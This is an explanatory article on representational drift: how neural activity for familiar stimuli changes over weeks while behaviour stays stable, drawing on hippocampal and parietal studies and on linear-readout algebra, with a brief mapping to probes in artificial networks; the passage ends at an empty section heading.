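# Representational drift and the stability of population readouts over time

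## What representational drift is and how it is measured

Representational drift is a slow change in the neural activity that accompanies a familiar stimulus, place or action, while the animal's behaviour stays the same. Neuroscientists discovered it when they began recording the same neurons for weeks. For example, when a mouse runs through the same enclosure over a month, many of the hippocampal cells that fired at a given spot in the first week no longer fire there in the fourth, and other cells fire there instead. Researchers have since reported drift in the parietal cortex of mice navigating a learned maze, and in olfactory and visual cortex. But most studies of motor areas have not found it, as Driscoll, Duncker and Harvey note in their review *Representational drift* (2022).

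When several teams first reported drift, many colleagues blamed slipped electrodes or poor analysis, according to The Transmitter's *What 'drifting representations' reveal about the brain*. About 100 neuroscientists later met at the Janelia Research Campus to debate it. At the start, five voted that drift was a measurement artefact or the result of weak statistics, and by the end nobody firmly held that view. The vote is weak evidence because the voters had chosen to attend a meeting on drift, but the recordings have become hard to attribute to such errors.

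Other brain areas use the activity of these cells to produce a decision or a movement, and neuroscientists call the rule that converts one into the other a readout. They also fit readouts on a computer to find out what a set of recorded neurons encodes. If the activity changes but the brain's readout does not, the output should eventually go wrong. Since behaviour holds up, either the activity changes in ways that barely affect the readout's output, or something keeps adjusting the readout, or both.

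### The definition

*Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) defines drift as a change in the neural representation of a task without a change in performance on that task. The change must also be cumulative, meaning that it does not return to where it began. A task here is any set of inputs about which an animal or a network has to make a decision, such as a set of odours to tell apart.

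The word "cumulative" distinguishes drift from ordinary neural noise. A cell can fire five spikes in response to an odour on one trial and eight on the next, because synapses release transmitter partly by chance and because attention and excitability fluctuate. This noise makes two recordings differ by about the same amount whether they are one day or thirty days apart, whereas drift makes the difference grow with the interval. Researchers can therefore test for drift by plotting the similarity between recordings against the time between them.

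Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in their preprint, *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*. They imaged the cortex of six mice in up to 14 sessions over 47 days as the animals walked a figure-8 maze. The correlation between activity patterns at the same maze position fell from 0.466 for neighbouring sessions to 0.117 for the most distant ones. The fall fitted an exponential decay with a time constant of 9.5 sessions, roughly a month, and adding a permanent floor to the curve did not improve the fit.

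In *Representational drift under spontaneous activity* (2025), the correlation between sessions was typically about 0.4, and the size of the change hardly depended on the time between sessions. It is therefore doubtful whether this change counts as drift by the cumulative criterion. Activity that is no further from its starting point after weeks than after days may be slow noise within a bounded region, although drift that finished before the second recording would look the same.

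Learning and forgetting also change neural activity, but performance changes with it. Drift is harder to distinguish from learning in experiments than in theory, because an animal at 95% correct may still be refining how it does the task, and may also be learning outside the experiment. Rule, O'Leary and Harvey (2019), in *Causes and consequences of representational drift*, point out that the neurons under study probably serve many of the animal's other activities, so apparent drift in one task may result from learning something else. The definition of drift also assumes that inputs and behaviour are identical at both times, which is rarely true of real animals. Van der Veldt and colleagues therefore recommend long recordings with as many sampling points as possible.

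Driscoll and colleagues object to both words in the term "representational drift." They argue that neural activity that leads a mouse to turn right need not represent the cue that signaled the turn, and that "drift" has a specific meaning in physics, distinct from diffusion, which nobody has shown to apply to these changes in neural activity.

### Following the same neurons for weeks

Most of the evidence comes from calcium imaging. Researchers give neurons a gene for a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the cell fires, and film the tissue through a window in the skull. A cell that does not fire may not show up at all, so a silent neuron is hard to tell from a lost one. One remedy is to label every neuron in a second colour, so that silent cells remain visible. An image of mouse auditory cortex in *What memory has to balance*, an article from the Catalan mathematics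 institute CRM, shows every neuron in red and activity in green.

Software then has to match the cells recorded in one session to those recorded in another. Sheintuch, Rubin and colleagues (2017), in *Tracking the Same Neurons across Multiple Days in Ca2+ Imaging Data*, estimate the probability that two neighbouring cells from different sessions are the same neuron, and report error rates below 5%. Both kinds of matching error can look like drift. If the software treats two different cells as one, that cell seems to have changed its tuning, meaning the way its activity depends on a variable such as position or odour. If it treats one cell as two, one neuron seems to have fallen silent and a new one seems to have become active. This second error is a problem because neurons dropping out and others entering is the most common change that Rule and colleagues describe.

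Even when the software works, most cells are not found in every session. *CaImAn an open source tool for scalable calcium imaging data analysis* gives a six-day example with 686 distinct active cells, of which 162 appeared on all six days and 172 on only one. Peters and colleagues matched about half of their cells between any two sessions, and the share they could follow through N sessions was close to 1/N, or about 7% for 14 sessions. Claims about "the population" over many weeks are therefore often based on a small fraction of its cells.

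The alternative is an electrode that stays in the brain. A Neuropixels probe is a thin shank with recording sites about 20 micrometres apart, so one spike registers at many sites, and its shape across those sites serves as the neuron's signature. But brain tissue slides along the shank, which moves the signature to different sites. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Density-based longitudinal neuron tracking in high-density electrophysiological recordings*, estimated this motion in rats and corrected for it. In one example from motor cortex, the correction raised the correlation between a neuron's spike shapes on two days from 0.89 to 0.97. Over 18 sessions they found 533 distinct neurons in that animal, only 56 of which were present throughout.

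Matching neurons across recordings by their tuning tends to exclude exactly those neurons whose tuning has changed, which makes tuning look more stable than it was. For this reason, Huang and colleagues use responses to task events in the early rounds of matching but not in the final one. Van Beest, Bimbard and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking neurons across days with high-density probes*, use spike shape alone. Their program matched 42% of units on consecutive days. When the experimenters reinserted the probe each day, leaving almost no chance of recording the same neuron again, it matched 1.9%, a rough indication of how often its matches are false. It misses true matches far more often. In *An adaptable, reusable, and light implant for chronic Neuropixels probes*, the same software matched only 50% of neurons between two recordings made on the same day, when drift could hardly have removed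 the other half.

Driscoll and colleagues think artefacts cannot account for all of the measured drift. Implants and indicator proteins damage tissue, but electrical and optical methods, which cause different damage, give similar rates of drift. Stronger evidence is that drift in the same animal can be faster for some stimuli than for others. A slipping probe or a faulty program for matching neurons across sessions would affect familiar and unfamiliar odours equally.

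Unmeasured behaviour is harder to rule out as a cause of apparent drift. Arousal strongly affects neural activity, and *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* examines how far such fluctuations can be mistaken for drift. Peters and colleagues measured force on the head mount as well as position and speed, and statistically removing the behavioural contribution slowed the decay only slightly, from a time constant of 9.5 sessions to 11.4. A weakness of their experiment is that the mice had little opportunity to fail, because the robotic mount kept each mouse on a set path and the reward came automatically. The reward was also moved to the other side of the maze from session 11.

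### When change is harmless to a readout

Some algebra makes the puzzle more exact. Write the activity of N neurons as a vector r = (r1, r2, …, rN), with one entry per neuron. This joint activity is the population code. The simplest readout gives each neuron a weight and adds up:

y = w·r = w1r1 + w2r2 + … + wNrN

The vector w is the coding direction. Moving r along w changes y, and moving r at right angles to w leaves y alone. If the response to some input changes from r to r + Δr, the output changes by w·Δr, so the change does no harm to this readout exactly when

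w·Δr = 0.

All the changes that satisfy this condition make up the readout's null space. For a choice between two options, the condition is stricter than necessary, since y only has to stay on the correct side of a threshold. Rule and colleagues illustrate the null space with two neural signals whose sum carries the information. If one rises while the other falls by the same amount, the sum doesn't change.

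A single linear readout of 1,000 neurons has a 999-dimensional null space, so a random change in their activity puts on average only a thousandth of its squared length along w. Rule and colleagues conclude that even random drift will lie mostly in the null space when the population has many more dimensions than the task. The argument is sound but limited, because a population that encodes many variables has many coding directions, and small errors along each of them add up over weeks. Driscoll and colleagues cite evidence that drift reaches the coding directions and degrades decoding if nothing corrects it. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, a study of parietal cortex, starts from the question of whether drift stays within a "null coding space".

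### Four neurons

A readout of four neurons could distinguish two stimuli, A and B, by computing r1 + r2 − r3 − r4. A positive output means A and a negative output means B.

| Response | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, day 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B, day 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| A, after harmless drift | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B, after harmless drift | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
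| A, if neurons 1 and 3 exchange responses | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | −6 |
| B, if neurons 1 and 3 exchange responses | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

On day 1, neurons 1 and 4 respond to A, and neurons 2 and 3 respond to B. After the harmless drift, all four have reversed their preferences, because neurons 1 and 2 swapped responses and so did neurons 3 and 4. An experimenter who looked only at single cells would report that the responses had changed completely, yet the outputs are still 2 and −2. The neurons in each pair have equal weights in the readout, so swapping their responses doesn't change the output. For A, the change is Δr = (−4, 4, 2, −2), and w·Δr = −4 + 4 − 2 + 2 = 0.

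If neurons 1 and 3 instead exchange their day-1 responses and the other two stay the same, only half the neurons have changed. But the weights of neurons 1 and 3 have opposite signs, so the outputs become −6 and 6, and the readout classifies every A as a B.

Correlation, the usual measure of similarity, makes the harmless drift look like the larger change. The correlation between the day-1 pattern for A and the later one is −0.82 after the harmless drift and −0.45 after the exchange, which wrecks the readout. The distance between A and B doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because it is √40, or about 6.3, on day 1 and in both later versions.

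This holds for any rotation of activity space, which turns every pattern r into r' = Qr, where Q is a matrix with QᵀQ = I (the condition also admits reflections and exchanges of neurons). Rotations preserve all distances and angles between patterns, but they do not in general preserve w·r. To recover the old output, the weights must rotate too, because (Qw)·(Qr) = w·r. For the exchange of neurons 1 and 3, Qw is (−1, 1, 1, −1), and these weights again give outputs of 2 and −2. The exchange preserved the information about A and B, but the old weights could not recover it.

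### Frozen readouts, refitted readouts and geometry

*Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, a modelling paper, lists four ways in which experimenters have quantified drift: falling correlations between firing rates, shifts in preferred stimulus, neurons whose responses appear and disappear, and the declining performance of a decoder fitted on one day and applied on others, which is the only measure of the four that tests a readout.

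A researcher fits a frozen readout at one time and applies it later without change. If it succeeds, activity along its coding direction still represents the same thing. A refitted readout is trained afresh on the later activity, so it tests only whether the information is still present. In the exchange of neurons 1 and 3, the frozen readout fails completely and the refitted one is perfect, so a statement that "decoding remained stable" is hard to interpret without knowing which readout was used. Success with a refitted readout also does not explain how the animal copes, because the brain cannot rely on a researcher to refit its readouts from labelled trials. It would need compensating plasticity, which is change in downstream connections that keeps the output correct. Theoretical work suggests that small weight changes every few days would be enough, but Driscoll and colleagues describe the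 mechanisms that would coordinate them as unknown.

Failure of a frozen readout is also ambiguous, because experimenters record only some of the neurons. Suppose that in the example they record only neurons 1 and 3 and fit the readout r1 − r3. It gives 4 for A and −4 for B on day 1, but −2 for A and 2 for B after the harmless drift. The frozen readout fails even though the full population's readout did not change. *Stability through plasticity* reports the same problem in its simulations, where a fixed linear readout can exist but be hard to detect from part of the population.

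Representational geometry, the set of distances and angles between the patterns for different inputs, is a separate property. Peters and colleagues computed how similar the activity was between every pair of 36 maze positions in each session, and found that these similarity maps correlated at 0.957 between sessions. They also found the rotation or reflection that best aligned one session's patterns with another's, which raised the correlation between matched patterns from 0.334 to 0.979. The second result is hardly independent of the first, since patterns with the same lengths, distances and angles can always be aligned this way. Neither result shows that a readout fixed in the first session would have worked in the last.

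Geometry also cannot reveal whether cells were mismatched. If the matching program had confused neurons 1 and 3, the results would be the same as if the two neurons had really exchanged responses. In both cases, the distances would be unchanged and the frozen readout would fail. Similarity maps within a session do not depend on which cell is which, so matching errors do not affect them.

### Terms for artificial networks

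Researchers can run the same tests on artificial neural networks, although the terms differ. A network passes each input through a series of layers. The values of a layer's units are called its activations, and they correspond to r. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection. This phase is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Fine-tuning is further training on narrower data, and post-training is the set of fine-tuning stages that turn a base model into an assistant.

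A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on a model's activations to detect a property of the input, such as whether a statement is true. A concept direction is a direction in activation space that separates inputs with the property from inputs without it. Researchers often use the weights of a linear probe, or the difference between the two groups' average activations, as this direction. Both vectors are versions of w. A probe fitted before a model is updated and applied afterward is a frozen readout.

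Artificial neural networks avoid many of the measurement problems biologists face, because every unit is visible and keeps its place from one saved version to the next, and the input can be exactly the same. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, used this to measure drift in the strict sense. They trained a recurrent network on 18 tasks in turn while rehearsing stored examples of the old ones, and after each task they presented the same test inputs from an earlier task. Accuracy almost always stayed at 0.95 or above, while the similarity between the network's activity patterns fell to 0.59 between the versions furthest apart in training. The requirement of unchanged performance needs more care with language models, because developers usually fine-tune a model to change what it does. A shift in activations therefore counts as drift only for tasks on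 which the model performs as before.

Researchers commonly evaluate probes by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With A as the positive class, the frozen four-neuron readout has an AUC of 1 on day 1 and 0 after neurons 1 and 3 exchange responses. A readout refitted each day would have an AUC of 1 on both days.

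## Place cells in the hippocampus

The hippocampus is a curved structure deep in each hemisphere of the mammalian brain. Damage to it and the surrounding tissue can destroy the ability to form new memories of events. *Memory engram stability and flexibility* (Zaki and Cai, 2024) retells the best-known case, that of the patient H.M. In 1953 surgeons removed the inner part of both his temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy. He could still learn motor skills and recall older events, but he had great difficulty forming new memories of everyday life.

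Many of the main neurons in the hippocampus are place cells. A place cell fires when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field, and is mostly quiet elsewhere. Different cells have fields in different spots, so a researcher who knows the fields can infer the animal's location from which cells are firing. When the animal is in a different enclosure, some cells stop firing, others start, and many of the rest have fields in new positions.

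Most work on hippocampal drift concerns CA1, a subregion near the end of the hippocampal circuit. Signals pass from the dentate gyrus through CA3 to CA1, which also receives input directly from the entorhinal cortex and sends output to other brain areas. Place fields in CA1 can form quickly. A plateau potential, which is a long, strong depolarisation of a cell's dendrites, strengthens inputs active within several seconds of it, and Zaki and Cai note that a single plateau potential is enough to create a field.

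Researchers expected place fields to stay in the same locations once an animal knew a place well. In *Time and experience are independent determinants of representational drift in CA1*, Lee and Brandon (2023) write that a 2013 experiment at Stanford University challenged that view.

### Forty-five days on one track

The Stanford team fixed a microscope weighing less than two grams to each mouse's skull, so the animals could run freely while it filmed calcium signals in CA1. Four mice ran back and forth along an 84-centimetre track to get water at the ends, in ten imaging sessions over 45 days. The team found between 515 and 1,040 active cells in each mouse, and 2,960 in total.

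About 31% of these cells were active in any one session throughout the 45 days, but the set of active cells changed. More than half of all the cells were active in only one or two sessions, and 2.8% were active in all ten. A cell active in one session had about a 60% chance of being active again five days later and about a 40% chance after 30 days. If a random 31% of the cells had been active in each session, that chance would have been 31%, so a month of turnover had removed most of the overlap beyond chance.

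The team counted a cell as having a place field only if its activity carried statistically significant information about the mouse's position, so fewer cells had a place field than were active. Of the cells with a field in one session, about 25% had one again five days later and about 15% after 30 days. These percentages are low but well above the 6 to 9% expected by chance, given that only 178 to 268 of the 2,960 cells had a field on a given day.

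The cells that returned usually kept their old place fields. The median shift was 3.5 centimetres, compared with a median field width of 24, and the shifts were no larger after 30 days than after five. Drift on this track was therefore mainly a change in which cells took part.

The team also tested whether the returning cells were enough to locate the mouse. They used a Bayesian decoder, which learns from one day's recording how likely each cell is to be active at each position. Given the cells active at some later moment, it calculates how probable each position is. In the simplest version, which treats the cells as independent, the calculation is

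p(x | a1, …, aN) ∝ p(x) · p(a1 | x) · … · p(aN | x),

where x is a position and ai is the activity of cell i. When the training and test data came from the same day, the median error was nearly always below 7 centimetres. Decoders trained on one day and tested up to 30 days later had median errors of about 7 to 13 centimetres. These are frozen readouts, and the worst of their median errors was about 15% of the track's length.

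The indicator protein detected bursts of spikes well but single spikes poorly, so some cells that seemed to have dropped out may have been firing weakly. The team thought it unlikely that cells kept representing position with single spikes alone, because those cells would have had to fire no bursts for a whole session. The agreement between old and new fields is also evidence against errors in matching cells across sessions, since a program that confused neighbouring cells would have produced fields at unrelated positions.

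Later studies have found more movement of the fields themselves. According to *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift*, experiments in mice have found that most CA1 cells change their firing rates or field locations over days. By several measures, maps of the same environment at different times come to differ as much as maps of two environments. The kind of change matters to a readout because a cell that falls silent removes some evidence about position, whereas a cell whose field moves supplies wrong evidence.

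### Separating elapsed time from experience

When a mouse visits the same track at regular intervals, the number of visits increases with the number of days, so drift could depend on either. In *Time and experience differentially affect distinct aspects of hippocampal representational drift*, Geva, Deitch and colleagues separated the two by having each mouse visit two familiar environments at different intervals. The intervals were two and four days, according to Geva's earlier conference abstract, *Differential effects of time and experience on hippocampal representational drift* (2022).

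Over eight days, a mouse on this schedule makes four further visits to one environment and two to the other. If drift depends on elapsed time, the two maps should have changed equally, whereas if it depends on experience, the map of the more frequently visited environment should have changed more. The maps can also be compared after four further visits to each environment, which take eight days in one and sixteen in the other. In that comparison, the maps should have changed equally if drift depends on experience, and the map of the less frequently visited environment should have changed more if it depends on elapsed time.

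Changes in how active the cells were depended mostly on elapsed time, while changes in their spatial tuning depended mostly on experience. The changes in tuning were specific to one environment, but the changes in activity were common to both. A cell that became less active in one environment over a week therefore tended to become less active in the other, as one would expect if something about the whole cell had changed. Such a decline could also explain part of the turnover on the Stanford track, because a cell whose activity falls far enough drops out of the active group.

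Older electrode recordings show a similar change in rates. The review *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* describes an experiment in which animals spent eight ten-minute sessions in the same box over two and a quarter days. The firing rates of CA1 cells grew steadily less similar to those in the first session, while the fields of the example cells stayed in the same places. Because the animals kept returning to the box, this experiment alone could not show that time caused the change.

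A little algebra shows why the distinction matters to a readout. Write the response of cell i at position x as ai·φi(x), where ai is how strongly the cell fires and φi(x) is the shape of its tuning. A linear readout computes

y(x) = w1a1φ1(x) + w2a2φ2(x) + … + wNaNφN(x).

A change in ai scales the cell's contribution but leaves it at the same positions. If many cells cover each position and their rates change independently, much of the resulting error averages out. A change in φi moves the contribution to the wrong position. Experience may therefore degrade a fixed readout of position more than the passage of time does, even if both lower the correlation between sessions by the same amount.

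Khatib, Ratzon and colleagues (2022), in *Experience, not time, determines representational drift in the hippocampus*, looked at shorter intervals. Their maze had two similar tracks joined by a chamber. Doors between the chamber and the tracks let the experimenters control how long a mouse spent on each track. The mice knew both tracks from several days of training. The more time they spent running on a track, the more the hippocampal map of it changed, regardless of the total time between visits.

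The preprint's title is broader than this result. The published version, as Lee and Brandon cite it, limits the claim to drift "within day". This limit matters because Geva and colleagues found an effect of time over days and weeks. In medial prefrontal cortex, time seems to matter more than experience for tuning too. *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules* compared trained mice that performed a task daily for a week with mice that had a week's pause. The small changes in tuning were the same in both conditions, and decoders trained on the first day predicted position and trial outcome equally well after either week.

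Some of the change that Khatib and colleagues measured may be due to learning. With more experience, the number of place cells fell and the spatial information in their activity rose, so the map was becoming more efficient even though the track was familiar. *A manifold neural population code for space in hippocampal coactivity dynamics* reports a similar but slower change in six mice. The pattern of place fields seen in the third week was already present in the second week but not in the first, which suggests that tuning was still improving early on.

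### Hidden changes in cues and behaviour

Unnoticed changes in behaviour or cues could also slowly change the map, for example if a mouse began to run faster or stay close to a different wall. Lee and Brandon point out that this is a particular problem for studies of experience, since an active animal is always varying its behaviour. Both teams ran control analyses, and the behavioural differences they measured did not explain their effects.

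If uncontrolled cues or habits cause most of the drift in hippocampal maps, drift should slow when they vary less. The most direct way to test this is to control what the animal senses. *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* (2025) did this with multisensory virtual reality. The mice ran through identical virtual mazes, according to Neuroscience News' *Your Brain Maps the Same Path Differently Every Time*. The maps still drifted, and differences in the sensory environment or in behaviour had no detectable effect on the rate. The best predictor was the excitability of individual cells, and more excitable cells drifted less.

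This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the objection, but it does not rule out effects too small to detect, or internal changes such as boredom, which an experimenter cannot hold constant by repeating a scene.

The main counterexample to drift comes from bats, whose place cells keep exceptionally stable tuning when the animals fly fixed routes, as van der Veldt and colleagues note in their review. Other neuroscientists have cited the bat recordings as a reason to suspect that uncontrolled behaviour explains some of the drift in rodents. On that view, a bat's cells look stable because the bat repeats almost exactly the same movement on each flight.

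Reproducible behaviour does not fully explain why the bats' maps were stable, because the mice in virtual reality also behaved very reproducibly and their maps drifted. The experiments differed in more than species, however. A flying bat moves through real space, so vision, balance and feedback from its own movements all agree. In virtual reality the scene moves while the mouse stays in place, and some of those signals are missing or in conflict. A map with fewer reliable inputs might be easier to change. The bats also fly routes they know well, whereas experimenters choose the mouse's maze and how often it visits. Changing one of these factors within a single species would be more informative than further comparisons between bats and mice.

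Some sudden changes in the map also look like drift when researchers average over sessions. Sheintuch, Geva and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple maps of the same spatial context can stably coexist*, found that CA1 can have several distinct maps of one familiar track and switch between them from visit to visit, without any apparent change in cues or behaviour. Each map can be stable, but two sessions that use different maps will have a low correlation. Because a later session may return to the first map, this switching does not meet the cumulative criterion for drift.

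In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2025) inhibited the granule cells of the dentate gyrus while mice repeatedly visited familiar virtual environments. Drift in CA1 fell markedly, so it depends on upstream activity and cannot come purely from random changes in CA1's own synapses. The result is less decisive about whether hidden cues cause the drift. Neuroscientists think granule cells help to distinguish similar experiences, so inhibiting them might have made CA1 less sensitive to small differences between visits.

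GoodSmith and colleagues also found that drift was concentrated around the transitions between episodes and did not build up continuously during them. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest reading of Khatib and colleagues, in which every extra minute of running adds a little drift. Sheintuch, Geva and colleagues (2023), in *Organization of hippocampal CA3 into correlated cell assemblies*, found that place cells in CA3 are more precise and more stable than those in CA1. If CA3 sends CA1 a fairly steady signal, much of CA1's drift must arise either in the connections between them or in CA1's other inputs.

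### How single place fields appear, persist and vanish

On a short track, a typical place cell has one field or none, so losing a field looks much like losing the cell. In *Single‐Field Evolution Rule Governs the Dynamics of Representational Drift*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) used mazes large enough to distinguish the two. The correct path through their first maze was 8.88 metres long with 17 decision points, and place cells there had 6.7 fields on average. Chen and colleagues imaged CA1 in six mice for up to 56 days and recorded whether each field was active in each session.

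Some place fields vanished after one session while others in the same cell lasted for weeks, so the excitability of the whole cell cannot be the only thing that determines how long a field lasts. In the first maze, 91 fields stayed active without a break for at least 50 days.

The longer a place field had been active, the more likely it was to stay active, and the longer it had been silent, the less likely it was to return. A field that had just appeared had a 52.5% chance of being active in the next session, compared with 89.8% after eight consecutive active sessions. The chance that a silent field would return in the next session fell from 29.7% after one silent session to 3.5% after eight. Results were similar in a second maze and in a hairpin maze without decision points, so choosing a route was not the cause.

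Chen and colleagues turned this into what they call the single-field evolution rule. Let Pt be the probability that a field is active in session t. Then

Pt = f(Pt−1) if the field was active in session t−1,
Pt = g(Pt−1) if it was inactive,

where f raises the probability and g lowers it. They arrived at this form by training two kinds of sequence model on the histories of the fields, and more than 99% of the models' predictions changed in the direction the rule requires.

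Chen and colleagues applied this rule to 10,000 simulated fields that all began with the same probability of surviving, and removed any field that stayed silent for eight sessions. The remaining fields gradually split into a group almost sure to persist and a group almost lost. Many fields disappeared early on, but the loss later settled at about 1% of the remaining fields per session. A map can therefore become more stable as a place becomes familiar, even though the rule for each field never changes, provided that something else keeps the total number of fields steady.

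It is less clear that being active makes a field more durable, because the same pattern would appear if fields differed in durability from the start. Suppose half of all new fields have a fixed 90% chance of surviving each session and the other half have a 20% chance. The average chance of surviving the next session is 55% for new fields, 77% for fields that have survived one session, 87% after two and 89% after three. The average rises because most of the fragile fields have disappeared, even though no individual field has become more durable. An observer predicting whether a field will survive would still raise the estimate after a session in which the field was active and lower it after one in which it was silent, as the rule does.

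Chen and colleagues compared their rule with models based on behaviour, elapsed time and field properties, and versions of the rule predicted best. But measurable properties may not capture all the differences in durability, and the evidence on them is mixed. In the Stanford data, cells with very consistent fields within a session were no more likely than others to have a field again later, whereas *The Precision of Place Fields Governs Their Fate across Epochs of Experience* found that a field's precision on one day was associated with its drift over the following days. Experiments that Chen and colleagues cite give better support for a causal effect. Switching cells on or off with light changed a field's later strength within the same session, but nobody has shown that this effect accounts for the survival of fields over weeks.

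The mice in the maze were also learning for part of the experiment. Their share of correct decisions rose from 50.8% in the first session to 97.2% in the last, so the early turnover does not meet the strict definition of drift. But fields that formed in different sessions mostly had similar chances of surviving, which suggests that the rule also applied after performance levelled off.

### New environments and a familiar map

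Rule and colleagues thought that drift in a familiar place might come from learning other things with the same neurons. If so, more learning should speed up the drift. Elyasaf, Rubin and Ziv (2024) tested this prediction in *Novel off-context experience constrains hippocampal representational drift*. Mice visited a familiar track repeatedly over several weeks. When they spent an hour in a novel environment after each visit, their map of the familiar track changed more slowly.

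Elyasaf and colleagues suggest that each memory occupies its own region of activity space and that other memories limit how far it can drift, so storing more memories leaves each one less room. Their finding is consistent with this model but does not test it directly, because an hour of exploration also affects arousal and perhaps later sleep, either of which might stabilise a recent memory.

Chen and colleagues' experiment partly tested the same idea, because they introduced a second maze after about a month in the first. The chance that an established field in the first maze would survive kept rising, with no visible effect of the new maze. The mice returned to the same second maze until they knew it well, so they probably experienced less novelty than the mice in the other experiment. Neither experiment supports the prediction that learning elsewhere speeds up drift in a familiar map,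 although learning that reuses more of the same cells could still do so.

### What a downstream reader could use

Information about position clearly survives the drift. On the Stanford track, decoders trained and tested on the same day worked well throughout the experiment, so a refitted readout could still recover position. More surprisingly, the frozen decoders were still useful after a month, even though about 85% of the original place cells had lost their fields by then.

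To test a decoder across two days, the team used only the cells that had place fields on both days. This selection required knowledge of the later recording and removed the cells that had gained a field between recordings. A neuron downstream of CA1 cannot choose its inputs this way. If its connections from the cells that gained fields were very weak, it would receive a fainter version of the original signal and might still work. But those cells may also represent other environments, so their connections could be strong and would then add errors. Chen and colleagues also applied decoders across sessions and found that errors grew with the interval between sessions and shrank as training progressed, so a readout fixed late in training should last longer than one fixed at the start.

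Drift may disrupt a readout less when the readout needs less detail. *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift* examined whether CA1 activity continued to distinguish between environments of different shapes over 32 days. The drift lay mostly in the null space of a context readout, so a readout fixed early on could still work weeks later. The same drift could still disrupt a position readout, which has to distinguish many more patterns. A readout that estimated when an event took place would need some of the activity to change over time. *Hippocampal ensemble dynamics timestamp events in long-term memory* explored this possibility with two familiar tracks.

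The animals' behaviour adds little evidence about whether any brain area was still reading the map correctly. A mouse can run to the end of a straight track and drink without knowing its position to within ten centimetres. The large mazes required real choices, and the mice made them almost perfectly by the end. But they had practised for weeks, and Zaki and Cai describe studies, which other researchers dispute, suggesting that the hippocampus is no longer needed to recall a memory that old. If so, the map could drift without affecting performance because other areas had taken over.

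Recordings from neurons that receive hippocampal input would be more informative. Van der Veldt and colleagues report that neurons in the lateral septum, which is downstream of the hippocampus, have comparatively stable tuning. Either the septal neurons combine input from so many CA1 cells that the changes cancel out, or plasticity keeps adjusting their connections to compensate. Blocking plasticity at those connections while CA1 continues to drift could distinguish the two explanations, because septal tuning should deteriorate only if it depends on constant adjustment.

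## Parietal cortex during a learned navigation task

The hippocampal recordings did not show whether the mice still needed the drifting map, because other brain areas might have taken over a well-practised task. Neuroscientists could test this in the posterior parietal cortex, which receives input from several senses and sends output to structures involved in movement. In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) followed parietal neurons for weeks in mice that had already learned a maze. In other mice, they switched the area off to test whether the animals needed it for the task.

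### The maze and the recordings

Each mouse ran on a foam ball in front of a curved screen, which showed a virtual T-shaped maze that moved as the ball turned. In the first part of the 4.5-metre route, the walls were either black with white dots or white with black dots. The walls then had grey stripes, which were the same on every trial, until the mouse reached a junction. The reward was on the right after black walls and on the left after white walls, so the mouse had to choose a turn based on a cue it could no longer see. Mice took four to eight weeks to learn this.

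The team imaged five trained mice almost daily for three to eight weeks. Each session had about 200 trials and yielded 100 to 300 neurons from the upper layers of the cortex. Software identified cells by their activity separately for each day, and the team checked every match between days by eye. A cell that was completely inactive on some day was missing from that day's data, so the team may have underestimated how many cells gained or lost task-related activity.

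The mice chose correctly on nearly every trial throughout. They were already near perfect on the first ten trials of each day, so they were not forgetting the task overnight and relearning it.

The team silenced the area in four other mice by using light to activate inhibitory neurons on randomly chosen trials. Correct choices fell from about 85% to just above chance. The effect was similar weeks after performance had levelled off, although only one or two mice contributed to the latest measurements. Silencing the area during the first half of the approach to the junction was very disruptive, but silencing it during the second half had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.06).

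Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that the inhibition may have spread to neighbouring areas. But it probably did not just impair the animals' vision. *Choice-specific sequences in parietal cortex during a virtual-navigation decision task*, an earlier study by the group (Harvey, Coen and Tank, 2012), found that mice could do a simple visually guided task without the parietal cortex, and described the memory-based task as dependent on it. The drift is hard to dismiss because it occurred in cells of an area that the mice apparently needed for the task.

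### How the responses changed

A typical parietal neuron fired briefly at one point in the maze, and together the neurons formed a sequence that covered the whole route. Over weeks, most of them left this sequence or moved to another place in it, while newly responsive neurons filled the gaps. Of the neurons with strong location tuning, 60% changed it within two weeks and 80% within 30 days. Noise accounts for some of this change, since by the team's criteria about 17% of activity peaks differed even between the odd and even trials of a single session.

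Responses to the two trial types also changed. On a given day, about 29% of active neurons distinguished black-cue trials from white-cue trials, but only about 2% of these did so on every day the team identified them. Only 4.7% of cells switched their preference from one trial type to the other, compared with the 45–50% expected if cell identities were shuffled between days. The rarity of these switches helps a readout of the turn because, as with place cells, lost responses do less harm than misleading ones.

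Small changes in how the mice ran might have produced some of these differences. To check, Driscoll and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each neuron on each day that predicted its activity from the mouse's position and running speed, the cue, the reward and the pauses between trials. They then used one day's model to predict the neuron's activity on another day. If the neuron's relation to behaviour had stayed the same, the old model should have worked even when the mouse ran differently. The predictions worsened as the interval between days grew, and over the longest intervals they were no better than assuming a constant firing rate. Only about 7% of neurons kept a consistent relation to behaviour over 10 to 20 days.

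Two of the mice then learned a third cue and later a fourth. Neurons that had recently responded to the old cues were more likely than others to respond to a new one. New learning would be most likely to speed up drift in an old representation when the two share neurons in this way. The responses changed faster within a session, but the rate of change across days stayed about the same. With two mice, a modest effect would have been easy to miss.

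### Decoding the turn

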